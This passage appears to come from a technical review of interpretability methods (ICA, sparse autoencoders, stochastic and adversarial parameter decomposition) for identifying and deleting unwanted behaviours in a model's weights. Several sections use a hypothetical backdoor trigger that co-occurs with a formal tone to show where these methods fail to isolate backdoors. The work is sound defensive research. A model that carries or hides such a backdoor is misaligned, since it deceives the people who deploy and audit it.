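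### Activations as samples

ICA needs many samples, but a weight matrix is a single object, so the usual solution is to run ICA on the activations that enter the matrix and split W along the resulting directions. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) proposes building such directions into the weights of networks whose nonlinear functions have no preferred basis.

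Early results from applying ICA to language models were discouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used ICA as a baseline and found that sparse autoencoders gave far more interpretable features in the early layers, although this advantage largely disappeared by layer 4. Liu and Han argue that the standard ICA software was partly responsible. Given a million activations from GPT-2 small, it reached a stable solution in only two of 12 layers. They scaled every activation to length one and accepted a solution once 95 percent of its components had stabilized, which raised the number of solved layers to ten. For the other two, they reduced the number of components.

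The resulting directions were much less Gaussian than random directions or those of sparse autoencoders. Human experts labeled 127 of 150 randomly chosen components with high confidence, and a second expert, using new prompts, found full support for 121 of these labels. One component, labeled as gaming language, scored 21.5 on a piece of video-game advice and 0.2 on a sentence about a dinner that had the same structure.

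None of this establishes that the sources are independent. An algorithm that searches for non-Gaussian directions will find some in most data, whether or not independent sources produced them. Barez and colleagues also caution that a network's features may not be independent. Some of Liu and Han's examples suggest dependence too. At the word "bank", for instance, components for finance, business, organizations and payment are all among the strongest. Scaling the activations to length one also makes the scores dependent, because with a full set of components, knowing all but one of the scores leaves at most two possible values for the last. In hundreds of dimensions, though, this constraint implies little about any particular pair of scores.

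Liu and Han also tested deletion by setting the components most associated with one category of text to zero and measuring how well probes could still recognize each category. When they deleted few components, ICA reduced recognition of the target category more selectively than public sparse autoencoders did. When they deleted many, the autoencoders matched or outperformed it, perhaps because ICA can't return more components than there are dimensions. The test changed activations, not weights, and measured recognition by probes instead of the model's behavior, so it is only indirect evidence about removal edits.

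### Rows of a weight matrix as samples

Most weight matrices have too few rows for ICA to treat each row of W as a sample. If a square matrix has linearly independent rows, then for each row there is a direction whose dot product is 1 with that row and 0 with all the others. The projections of the rows onto this direction are as far from Gaussian as possible, so ICA could return one such direction for each row, regardless of what the matrix had learned.

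The token embedding matrix, which gives every token its initial vector, is an exception. In GPT-2 small, it has 50,257 rows, or about 65 per dimension. Liu and Han applied ICA to the embeddings of their three models. In Qwen 3.5 2B, "king" and "queen" shared a component for royalty, while "queen" also had strong components for women and for the letter Q. A word's first letter may well be nearly independent of its meaning, but meanings are less likely to be independent of one another. For example, words for parents are usually also words for people.

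### Gradients as samples

The gradient of a training example is the direction in which that example pushes the weights. If each skill has its own direction, an example's gradient should be a mixture of the directions for the skills it requires. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) grouped tokens with similar gradients and found many coherent groups, on the admittedly unrealistic assumption that predicting each token takes only one skill. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) instead split the changes in a model's error during training into contributions from separate directions in weight space. In a model learning addition, one direction corresponded to adding digits and another to carrying, so two skills learned from the same examples can have separate directions in weight space.

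*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) looks for sparse combinations and, like the previous two methods, does not use ICA. It took one gradient from each of the 5,000 examples used to fine-tune a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and decomposed these gradients into 500 directions. Only 43 directions had examples whose original gradients were more than weakly similar, with an average cosine above 0.1. The clearest directions corresponded to kinds of task, such as arithmetic or correcting grammar, though grammar correction was spread over three directions.

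Adding a direction to the weights or subtracting it could change the model's behavior substantially. One direction raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33 to 94 percent or lowered it to zero, depending on the sign. Another stopped the model from asking for missing input, which it had done in 50 percent of the tests before the change. But the model then replied "Okay." to incomplete requests, and the opposite change made it wordier, so this direction probably mixes at least two behaviors. Surface patterns in the answers were measured, but damage to unrelated abilities was not.

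Independence seems doubtful for gradients because one example often involves several skills. A request for code, for instance, may also teach a model to use lists and explain its reasoning. The gradient of a long example also sums contributions from many tokens, which tends to make the mixture more Gaussian. Gradients of single tokens would suit ICA better, but there are far more of them to compute.

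### Fine-tuned models as samples

Finally, each sample could be the weight difference of a whole fine-tuned model. *Adapters as Data* (2026) studies a subset of a collection of about 65,000 LoRA adapters for an image generator, each trained to reproduce one artificial face. It uses an autoencoder, not ICA, and finds that the resulting representation can still be used to edit the faces. But the attributes of faces are not independent, since beards and long hair, for example, both depend on sex.

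Fine-tunes for related tasks may differ too little to separate their parts. In a pilot with three robot pick-and-place tasks, *PRISM* (2026) found that the adapters lay almost along a single direction. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) reports that two separate rounds of supervised fine-tuning gave markedly correlated weight differences, while those from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were nearly perpendicular to each other. But perpendicular weight differences don't imply independent sources, because ICA requires the amounts of the two kinds of change to vary independently across many models, whatever the angle between them. If some models were trained longer than others, all their learned behaviors could be stronger or weaker together, which would violate this requirement.

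An engineer with one suspect model has only one such sample. A developer who can train many models could do better by tossing a coin for each behavior in each model to decide whether that model learns it. The choices of training data would then be independent by design. The strengths of the behaviors in the weights might still depend on one another, because learning one behavior can make another easier or harder to learn.

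## When sparsity makes a dictionary unique

SVD, PCA and ICA never return more directions than the space has dimensions. If a network uses more units than it has dimensions, only a dictionary could list them all.

### Superposition

A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, so an orthogonal basis for the residual stream of GPT-2 small can list at most 768 units. But it has room for many more directions that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.04 in absolute value.

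Suppose a network assigns each of 4,096 features a random unit vector and reads a feature's strength by taking the dot product with its vector. Every other active feature adds a small error to the reading. If 40 others are active at strength one, the errors partly cancel and typically total about 0.23, which a threshold can remove. If all of them are active, the error is about 2.3, more than twice the signal. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in small autoencoders in 2022. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error, which are tight when the features are very sparse.

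### Spark

Suppose we know the dictionary D and want to find out which units produced an activation x = Dz. We need x to have only one code z with at most k nonzero entries. Whether it does depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent (some combination of them, with coefficients that aren't all zero, adds up to zero). If z and z′ both produce x, then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so it must be zero if 2k is smaller than the spark. The code is therefore unique whenever

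k < spark / 2.

For larger k, some activations have more than one code. Take three directions at 120 degrees in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

No two of the directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ are parallel, but d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, so the spark is 3 and a code is guaranteed to be unique only if it has one active unit. With two active units, the activation d₁ + 2d₂ also equals d₂ − d₃ and −d₁ − 2d₃. Unit 1 is active in the first and third of these codes but not in the second. Many sparse autoencoders allow only positive coefficients, which rules out the last two codes. This doesn't guarantee uniqueness in every dictionary, because if d₁ + d₂ = d₃ + d₄, both codes are positive.

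The spark can't exceed n + 1, because any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent. Almost every dictionary reaches this limit, so in 768 dimensions we would expect unique codes with up to 384 active units. But training may produce an exception. The ten pairs of opposite directions in Franco and colleagues' toy model have a spark of 2, so even a single active unit is ambiguous unless its coefficient must be positive. No known method can test the spark condition fast enough for large dictionaries, because the problem is NP-hard, as Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*.

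Even a unique code doesn't guarantee that we can delete one unit without affecting the others. Suppose a matrix W receives activations built from the three directions, and we want to remove its response to d₁ without changing its responses to d₂ and d₃. Since d₂ and d₃ span the plane, any edit that preserves both responses leaves W unchanged. A nonlinear function can solve this problem. Suppose three ReLU neurons have d₁, d₂ and d₃ as their read directions. On the input d₂, neuron 1 receives −0.5 and outputs zero, so deleting its read direction doesn't change the response to d₂, but it completely removes the response to d₁.

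### Recovering an unknown dictionary

In practice, we know neither the dictionary nor the codes. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, studied square dictionaries, which have n directions in n dimensions. They assumed that the directions are linearly independent, there is no noise, and each unit is active independently with the same small probability. About n log n samples are then enough to determine the dictionary and the codes, up to order and scale, with high probability. Far fewer samples would not be enough, because some units might never be active in them.

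The proof uses the pattern of one unit's strengths across all the samples. If every unit is active on 10 percent of samples, a mixture of two units is nonzero on about 19 percent. The true units' patterns are therefore the sparsest that any read direction can produce. To find them, Spielman and colleagues search for the w that minimizes the sum of |w · x| over the samples, subject to w · r = 1, where r is one of the samples or the sum of two. A successful search returns a row of D⁻¹, which is the read direction needed for a deletion.

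The search has stricter requirements than uniqueness does. It provably works with up to about √n active units and about n² log² n samples. Ignoring constants, that means 28 active units and 26 million samples for n = 768. Adamczak (2016), in *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm*, later proved that a version of the search needs only about n log n samples, as uniqueness does, which is about 5,000 by the same calculation.

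Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, allow the dictionary to have more directions than dimensions. Their theorem requires the spark condition and enough samples from every combination of k units. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces each sample with k active units must then match the original up to order and scale, regardless of which algorithm found it.

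With k = 1, every sample lies along one of the dictionary's directions, so the directions can be read from the samples. With k = 2, the samples in which units 1 and 2 are active fill a plane, and those in which units 1 and 3 are active fill another. The two planes meet only along d₁. Given enough samples, any other dictionary that fits them must have directions that span each of these planes, so it must include a direction along d₁.

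Garfinkle and Hillar extend the result to noisy data and show that not every combination has to occur. When the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it. The combinations that contain a given unit must have no other unit in common. For example, if there are 16 units and four are active at a time, the units can be arranged in a four-by-four grid, with only the rows and columns used as combinations. Each unit is the only one that its row and column share, so these eight combinations are enough instead of all 1,820. The theorem requires 43,688 samples in this case, compared with about 13 million for Hillar and Sommer's main construction.

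The strengths also have to vary enough that any four samples from the same combination are linearly independent. The guarantee weakens if we guess the wrong dictionary size. Given enough samples, a dictionary of 18 directions instead of 16 still includes at least 14 of the original directions, but with 32 directions there is no guarantee.

These sample sizes grow very quickly. For a dictionary of 4,096 directions with 40 active at a time, which is small by current standards, Garfinkle and Hillar's general formula gives a sufficient sample size of more than 10¹⁰⁰, so no one can cite the general theorem as a guarantee for a language model. Far fewer samples may be enough. For instance, Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, prove that a practical algorithm exactly recovers the dictionary when its directions overlap little.

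### Units that occur together

Suppose units 1 and 2 are always active together. Every combination that contains one also contains the other, so Garfinkle and Hillar's condition fails. The reason is that

s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ = s₁(d₁ + d₂) + (s₂ − s₁)d₂.

Replacing d₁ with d₁ + d₂ gives a dictionary that fits just as well with two active units, and so does any other pair of independent directions in the same plane, so the data determine only a block. If the two strengths are also proportional, the data lie on a line, and a single direction accounts for both units. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that methods based on reconstruction can't reliably separate such features without further assumptions. Independence is one such assumption. ICA uses the distribution of the strengths, whereas these theorems rely on which strengths are zero.

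Sparsity can favor the wrong dictionary even when only one behavior depends on the other. In the earlier backdoor example, the trigger always calls for a formal tone, but other prompts call for a formal tone alone. If both behaviors have strength one whenever they are active, the correct dictionary, d₁ and d₂, needs two units for a prompt with the trigger. The dictionary d₁ + d₂ and d₂ needs only one, so sparsity favors the same wrong directions that ICA returned.

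Researchers call this absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent (one of an autoencoder's coefficients, together with its directions) for words that start with L. If another latent responds specifically to "lion", the general one may not activate on that word. In the backdoor example, deleting the latent for formal tone would not affect prompts that contain the trigger.

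### Guarantees for sparse autoencoders

The theorems above concern ideal solutions or specialized algorithms, while researchers usually train sparse autoencoders by gradient descent. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a training method of this kind recovers every feature under specific conditions when the data come from the paper's statistical model. In that model, every activation is a sum of a few unknown feature directions with nonnegative coefficients, and there may be more features than dimensions. During training, the method adjusts each latent's bias, a constant added to its input, to control how often the latent is active.

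They then applied a modified version to language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. This version found more consistent features across training runs than TopK, the common design that fixes the number of nonzero coefficients. The experiments support the method, but they don't establish that the activations follow the statistical model, and the proof doesn't cover activations that don't.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid assuming that true features exist. They ask when two independently trained autoencoders must have nearly the same dictionary and the same codes. Their theorem requires low reconstruction error on almost all inputs, varied combinations of latents, varied strengths within each combination, and a quantitative version of the spark condition:

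(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

Here ‖z‖ is the length of z. The condition rules out linear dependence, which would allow a nonzero z with Dz = 0, and also rules out combinations that nearly cancel. It has to hold only for the latents active on any two inputs that actually occur, so researchers can estimate δ from data. The disagreement between the two autoencoders goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

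Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. In the 120-degree example, two autoencoders could learn the same d₁, d₂ and d₃ and still encode the same activation differently.

The tests used 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time, in 768 dimensions. The synthetic data came from random directions with positive and negative coefficients, and the real data came from Pythia-160M. The modified autoencoders allow negative coefficients. The full version also has a penalty that encourages the condition above and an encoder that computes the codes in several steps.

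| Data | Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Cosine between matched directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Standard TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic | Negative coefficients allowed | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | Full version | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | Negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
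| Pythia-160M | Full version | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The last two columns compare separate training runs. The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. On synthetic data, the full version gave almost identical results in every run. On Pythia, it had the lowest reconstruction error but the worst agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimization. Alternatively, Pythia's activations may have no sparse dictionary of this kind, in which case better optimization would not help.

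### Different runs

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30 percent of their latents. With 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, they shared 42 percent, and even after nine runs, about 35 percent of one run's latents appeared in none of the others.

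Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions, so interpretability is no evidence that a latent would reappear. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and higher with longer training. An older design that penalizes the sum of the coefficients was more stable than TopK. The threshold is also lenient for deletion, since a cosine of 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees.

Good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary is stable either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of latents strictly matched the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

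Some of the instability may be rotation inside a block. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the latents that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that reappear across seeds. In that case, the same choice arises as with close singular values, between deleting one latent and deleting the whole subspace.

### Different sizes

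The user has to choose the size of the dictionary, which affects what the latents represent. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent in a smaller one. For example, a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder's latents could be a canonical set, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They inserted latents from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 small into smaller ones. Latents without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure"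 that resembled nothing in the dictionary with 768.

However, latents in a larger dictionary can be partly broken down into more basic ones, so a larger dictionary is not simply more complete. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It represented each direction as a combination of about four directions from a more basic set of 2,304. For example, the latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time. But the parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so many latents may contain information that their parts don't capture.

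Sparsity can favor latents that represent combinations of features. Suppose the data consist of shapes in three colors and three forms. Six latents, one for each color and form, can describe every shape with two active at a time, but nine latents for combinations such as "blue square" need only one. The uniqueness theorems don't rule this out, because they assume a fixed number of directions and varied strengths. Here, blue and square always occur at the same strengths, so all blue squares are the same point.

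The most encouraging evidence is a proof by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They assume that a true dictionary exists, with M directions and at most K active at a time, and that every combination of K features occurs at sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no exact alternative can use fewer active features, and any exact alternative with fewer directions must use at least 2K active features on some inputs.

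They also consider dictionaries that are too small. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and number the features from most to least common. A near-optimal dictionary with m directions recovers every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M),

where C is a constant. This requires the right sparsity and, for any two features, inputs on which one is active without the other. Increasing the size should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

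Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The threshold for a match was again a cosine of 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 percent of the directions for one model and 69 percent for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, while the overlap between PCA directions never exceeded 15 percent.

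Some splitting also reversed as the dictionary grew. A latent for words starting with "a" first became worse at detecting them, then better again. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had as many active latents as the largest ones, so overly strict sparsity may cause much of the splitting.

These results are compatible with the instability that Paulo and Belrose found. The roughly 2,900 persistent directions make up only about 2 percent of the largest dictionary, and the theory guarantees nothing about rare features. That is a serious limitation for someone looking for a backdoor. If the trigger never appears in the autoencoder's training text, there is no reason to expect a latent for it.

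Features that form a hierarchy raise another problem. If feature j is active only when feature i is, then for any λ

zᵢdᵢ + zⱼdⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)dᵢ + zⱼ(dⱼ − λdᵢ).

When λ is positive, both versions have the same features active on the same inputs, with positive coefficients, but different directions for feature j. Peng and colleagues therefore prove only that a large enough dictionary recovers which inputs such features are active on. That is enough for labeling latents, but the effect of deleting one also depends on its direction.

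### Structure in the data and structure in the weights

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq raised a more basic objection in 2025: a dictionary learned from activations may capture structure in the data that the model doesn't use. Uniqueness theorems don't rule this out, because they concern only the activations. Suppose the activations are sparse combinations of the three directions at 120 degrees, and the layer that receives them is the single row W = (1, 0). Its output is 1 on d₁ and −0.5 on both d₂ and d₃, so it doesn't distinguish units 2 and 3. A good dictionary would still separate them, because it depends on the activations and not on W.

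A later layer might still use the distinction. Training also puts some pressure on a network to drop distinctions that no layer uses, because they interfere with others. The objection therefore shows that a unique dictionary can contain unused structure, but not that this is common. Agreement between dictionaries trained on different texts doesn't show whether the network uses the structure they both contain, because the texts themselves have much of their structure in common. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that a wider dictionary supplies more candidate directions, but no evidence that these are the model's features.

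A latent can point along a true feature and still have no effect on it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of sparse autoencoders, traces one such failure to pairs of opposite features. Researchers usually ignore signs when they compare directions, so a latent along −d counts as a match for a feature along d. But if the encoder passes only positive coefficients, this latent is inactive when the feature is active, so deleting it then changes nothing.

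The weights have the opposite problem, because they can connect unrelated units. If one unit writes u to the residual stream and another reads v from it, the strength of the connection is v · u, which researchers call a virtual weight. With thousands of units in a few hundred dimensions, most of these dot products can't be zero. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) studies the consequences and defines interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

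Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream with 256 dimensions. They described it in terms of tokens, positions and 4,096 features that approximate its MLP, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, "E" has to follow the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes a prediction worse whenever it affects one. A poor dictionary can't be the cause, because the weight connects an input token to an output token, and both are known exactly.

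Turner and colleagues measured how much each virtual weight changes the model's predictions and, for a sample of them, whether removing the weight raises or lowers the model's error. A weight's size predicted neither well. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect on predictions raised the error, which is about 3.3 nats, by only about 0.01 nats. Most of the weights with the largest effects were helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

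In the sample, 48 percent of the weights were helpful on average. By another estimate, about 2.4 percent of the weights could account for 90 percent of the total benefit, but that is roughly 8 million weights, more than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that changing the basis would help more than ranking the weights in this one more accurately.

Removing a virtual weight also doesn't correspond to an edit of the original model. The direct path has 16.8 million virtual weights between tokens, but they all come from two matrices with about 2.1 million entries in total, so changing one virtual weight generally changes others. An engineer who knows that the connection from "IN" to "utions" is harmful still has to find a change to those matrices that removes it without affecting the useful connections.

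## Splitting weights by what each input needs

A dictionary describes a network's activations, so an engineer who finds an unwanted direction in the dictionary still has to work out which weights to change. Parameter decomposition instead tries to split each weight matrix into components that add up to it, so that the network needs only a few of them on any given input. To test whether an input needs a component, the method removes the component, runs the network and checks whether the output changes.

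When the two-behavior matrix W = a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ is split into these two components, the network needs only the first on the input d₁ and only the second on d₂, whereas it needs both singular components on both inputs. No other pair of components lets the network use only one per input, because a component that d₁ doesn't need must have a read direction perpendicular to d₁. In a plane, that leaves only b₂ and its multiples, and the same argument gives b₁ for the other component. The criterion therefore finds the correct split without assuming perpendicular directions or independent strengths, as long as inputs like d₁ and d₂ occur.

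### From attributions to random masks

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition, in which each part is a full set of weights for the whole network. As Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, the method uses gradients to estimate how important each part is for an input, then runs the network with the sum of the k most important parts as its weights. Training adjusts the parts until this reduced network gives the original output and all the parts sum to the original weights. A penalty keeps the rank of each part low.

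This was impractical beyond toy networks. A thousand parts take up as much memory as a thousand copies of the network, and the user has to guess k in advance. Gradients can also give very poor estimates of the effect of removing a part. Suppose a part supplies an input of 5 to a tanh neuron, whose output is then 0.9999. Because tanh is nearly flat at 5, the estimated drop in output from removing the part is only about 0.0009, but the output actually falls to 0.

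The stochastic method splits each matrix into rank-one components, which its inventors call subcomponents, and allows more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. It also replaces gradients with removal. Each component c has a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1 on each input x, which says how far one can turn the component down without changing the output. During training, a random number r_c between 0 and 1 sets the component's mask,

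m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c,

and the layer uses the matrix Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ in place of W. A component with importance 1 always stays fully on. A component with importance 0 can be on, off or anything in between. The output should stay approximately the same for every choice of the r's.

Measuring importance directly would take too many runs, so a very small network for each component c learns to predict it, as g_c(x), from the dot product v_c · x. If the prediction is too low, the masks sometimes remove something the model needs, and the model's output changes. A penalty on the sum of |g_c(x)|^p, with p > 0, keeps the predictions from being too high.

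The penalty also discourages pointless splitting. If we split a needed component into two halves, the network needs both, so the penalty rises from 1 to 2. By contrast, a squared penalty on a dictionary's coefficients can reward splitting, because replacing a coefficient of 1 with two coefficients of 0.5 along the same direction lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.5.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the stochastic method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered the mechanisms in all of them. One network represents features in superposition, and others spread a computation over several layers. Two had been almost impossible to decompose with the attribution-based method. However, some mechanisms consist of several components, and the researchers could group these correctly because they knew the mechanisms in advance.

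Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the method to a small attention model. They trained it on sequences in which a special token appears twice, the second time at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed the first appearance. To do this, the model first has to mark the token after the first appearance as following the special token, then find that token from the final position and copy it. The decomposition matched this account, with a single component in every query, key and value matrix except the last value matrix, which needed 11 because it has to transmit which of 128 tokens to copy.

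A decomposition can reproduce a model's output without reproducing every step that leads to it. The masked model's predictions were almost identical to the original's, but its attention pattern in the first layer differed, with a KL divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second layer.

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They warn that with so little data, most components go unused, and training can add computations the original model never performed to them. To prevent this, they masked only a random selection of layers at a time.

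### Why components must be removable in any combination

Invented components can pass a weak test. Suppose the data for the layer with a single weight of 5 contain three inputs. We can invent a component of 5 for each input and add a fourth component of −10, so that the four still sum to the weight. We then declare that only the component invented for a given input is important on that input. Keeping only that component gives the correct output, 5x, so each input needs only one component.

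Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same trick for a whole network. For every input in the data, they invent a component that reproduces the network's output on that input, then add a final component to supply the difference from the original weights. The result is a lookup table of the data, which can be built without looking inside the network and doesn't show how the network would handle a new input.

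Removing only some of the supposedly unimportant components reveals the false split. In the example with the weight of 5, leaving the second component on during the first input gives 10x instead of 5x, and leaving on only the first and fourth gives −5x. The stricter test requires every set of components that includes the important ones to give the right output. The undivided weight of 5 and the split 2 + 3 both pass, but the split needs both parts on every input, so the penalty on importance favors the undivided weight.

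Explanations that pass the stricter test can be combined. If one set of components is enough for one input and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together are enough for both. Removal edits also require the stricter test, because deleting a component should not affect the inputs on which it is unimportant, whatever else the engineer has deleted.

### The five loss terms of VPD

Random masks rarely include the worst combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random masks alone, a search could still find masks that made predictions worse than random masks did. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds such a search to training and minimizes a weighted sum of five terms.

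The first term keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights:

L_delta = (1/N) Σ (W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ)²,

where the outer sum covers all N entries of the matrices. Any remaining difference counts as an extra component whose importance is always zero, so the parts add up to W exactly.

The next two terms test removal. Let KL(r) be the KL divergence between the original predictions and those of the network with masks set by r. Then

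L_stochastic = the average of KL(r) over random r,
L_adversarial = the maximum of KL(r) over all r.

Training can only approximate the maximum. It improves r by gradient ascent, a few steps at a time.

For the last two terms, suppose a batch contains B texts with T positions each, and let s_c be the sum of |g_c|^p over all these positions. Then

L_importance = (1/BT) Σ_c s_c,
L_frequency = (1/BT) Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c).

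The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 therefore costs only 0.01 at the start but 0.40 at the end, which pushes small importances to zero. The total is

L = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_stochastic + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_delta.

In the first section's matrix (1, 1), the frequency term can separate the backdoor trigger from the medical questions. Suppose each occurs at four positions in a batch, and never together. The single component (1, 1) is important at eight positions. If we split it into (1, 0) and (0, 1), each part is important at four, so L_importance stays the same. But ignoring the factor 1/BT, the single component contributes 8 log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 to L_frequency, while the two parts together contribute 2 × 4 log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6. In real decompositions made before this term existed, some components similarly seemed to do two unrelated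 jobs, depending on whether the dot product with the read direction was strongly positive or strongly negative.

An unrestricted search for the worst masks would make the test too strict. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add noise of 0.01 to some quantity, with random signs. The noise mostly cancels, typically leaving a total of about 0.3, but a mask that removes every negative contribution leaves about 5. That mask depends on which signs the noise happens to have on a single input, and no engineer would choose it. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the same r for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition, so that the search has to find faults that recur across texts.

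### Co-occurring behaviors

None of the five terms solves the problem of behaviors that occur together. In the earlier example, every prompt with the trigger also calls for a formal tone, so the inputs are d₁ + d₂ and d₂. The correct split needs both components on d₁ + d₂. Now consider

W = (a₁ + a₂)b₁ᵀ + a₂(b₂ − b₁)ᵀ.

This split needs only its first component on d₁ + d₂ and only its second on d₂. Each time, the other component's read direction is perpendicular to the input, so removing some or all of that component changes nothing. The wrong split therefore passes the strict test and has a lower total importance. Its first component is the one ICA returned, and deleting it removes the formal tone along with the backdoor.

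More varied data would help. If the trigger sometimes appears in prompts that don't call for a formal tone, the input is d₁, on which the correct split needs one component and the wrong split needs two. The correct split has a lower L_importance if the trigger appears in such prompts more often than in prompts that do call for a formal tone. An engineer who knows the trigger can create these prompts, but someone looking for an unknown backdoor can't.

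### VPD on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 components for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. About 10,000 were still live at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 of these, or about 2 percent, had nonzero importance at a given position in a text.

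Keeping only the components with nonzero importance raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94 nats. The model had reached the same error after about 12 percent of its original training, so the discarded components still matter somewhat. Judging by its dimensions, the network that predicts importance has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model being decomposed.

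The number of live components, meaning those active at least once in a million tokens, hardly depended on how many components the user provided. Bushnaq and colleagues always found 6,500 to 7,000 live components when they provided between half and four times the original number. By contrast, transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a wider layer in which few units are active at a time, gained live units almost in proportion to their size. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting.

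A second comparison provides weaker evidence. In the smaller of two transcoders, 57 percent of units had more than one match in the larger one, while 2.7 percent of VPD's components had more than one match in a larger decomposition. But a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and many VPD components may have had no match.

VPD also found computations that SVD of single attention heads would miss. In the model's second layer, one query component and one key component together make several heads attend to the preceding tokens. Removing the interaction between these two components eliminated that attention in all the heads where it had been strong or moderate.

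Robustness to the worst masks was limited, as the evaluation with longer searches shows:

| Steps in the search for harmful masks | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The divergence was about 0.24 with random masks. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, and the masks found in the longest searches give a far higher divergence than that. These masks remove only components, or fractions of components, that are supposed to be unimportant.

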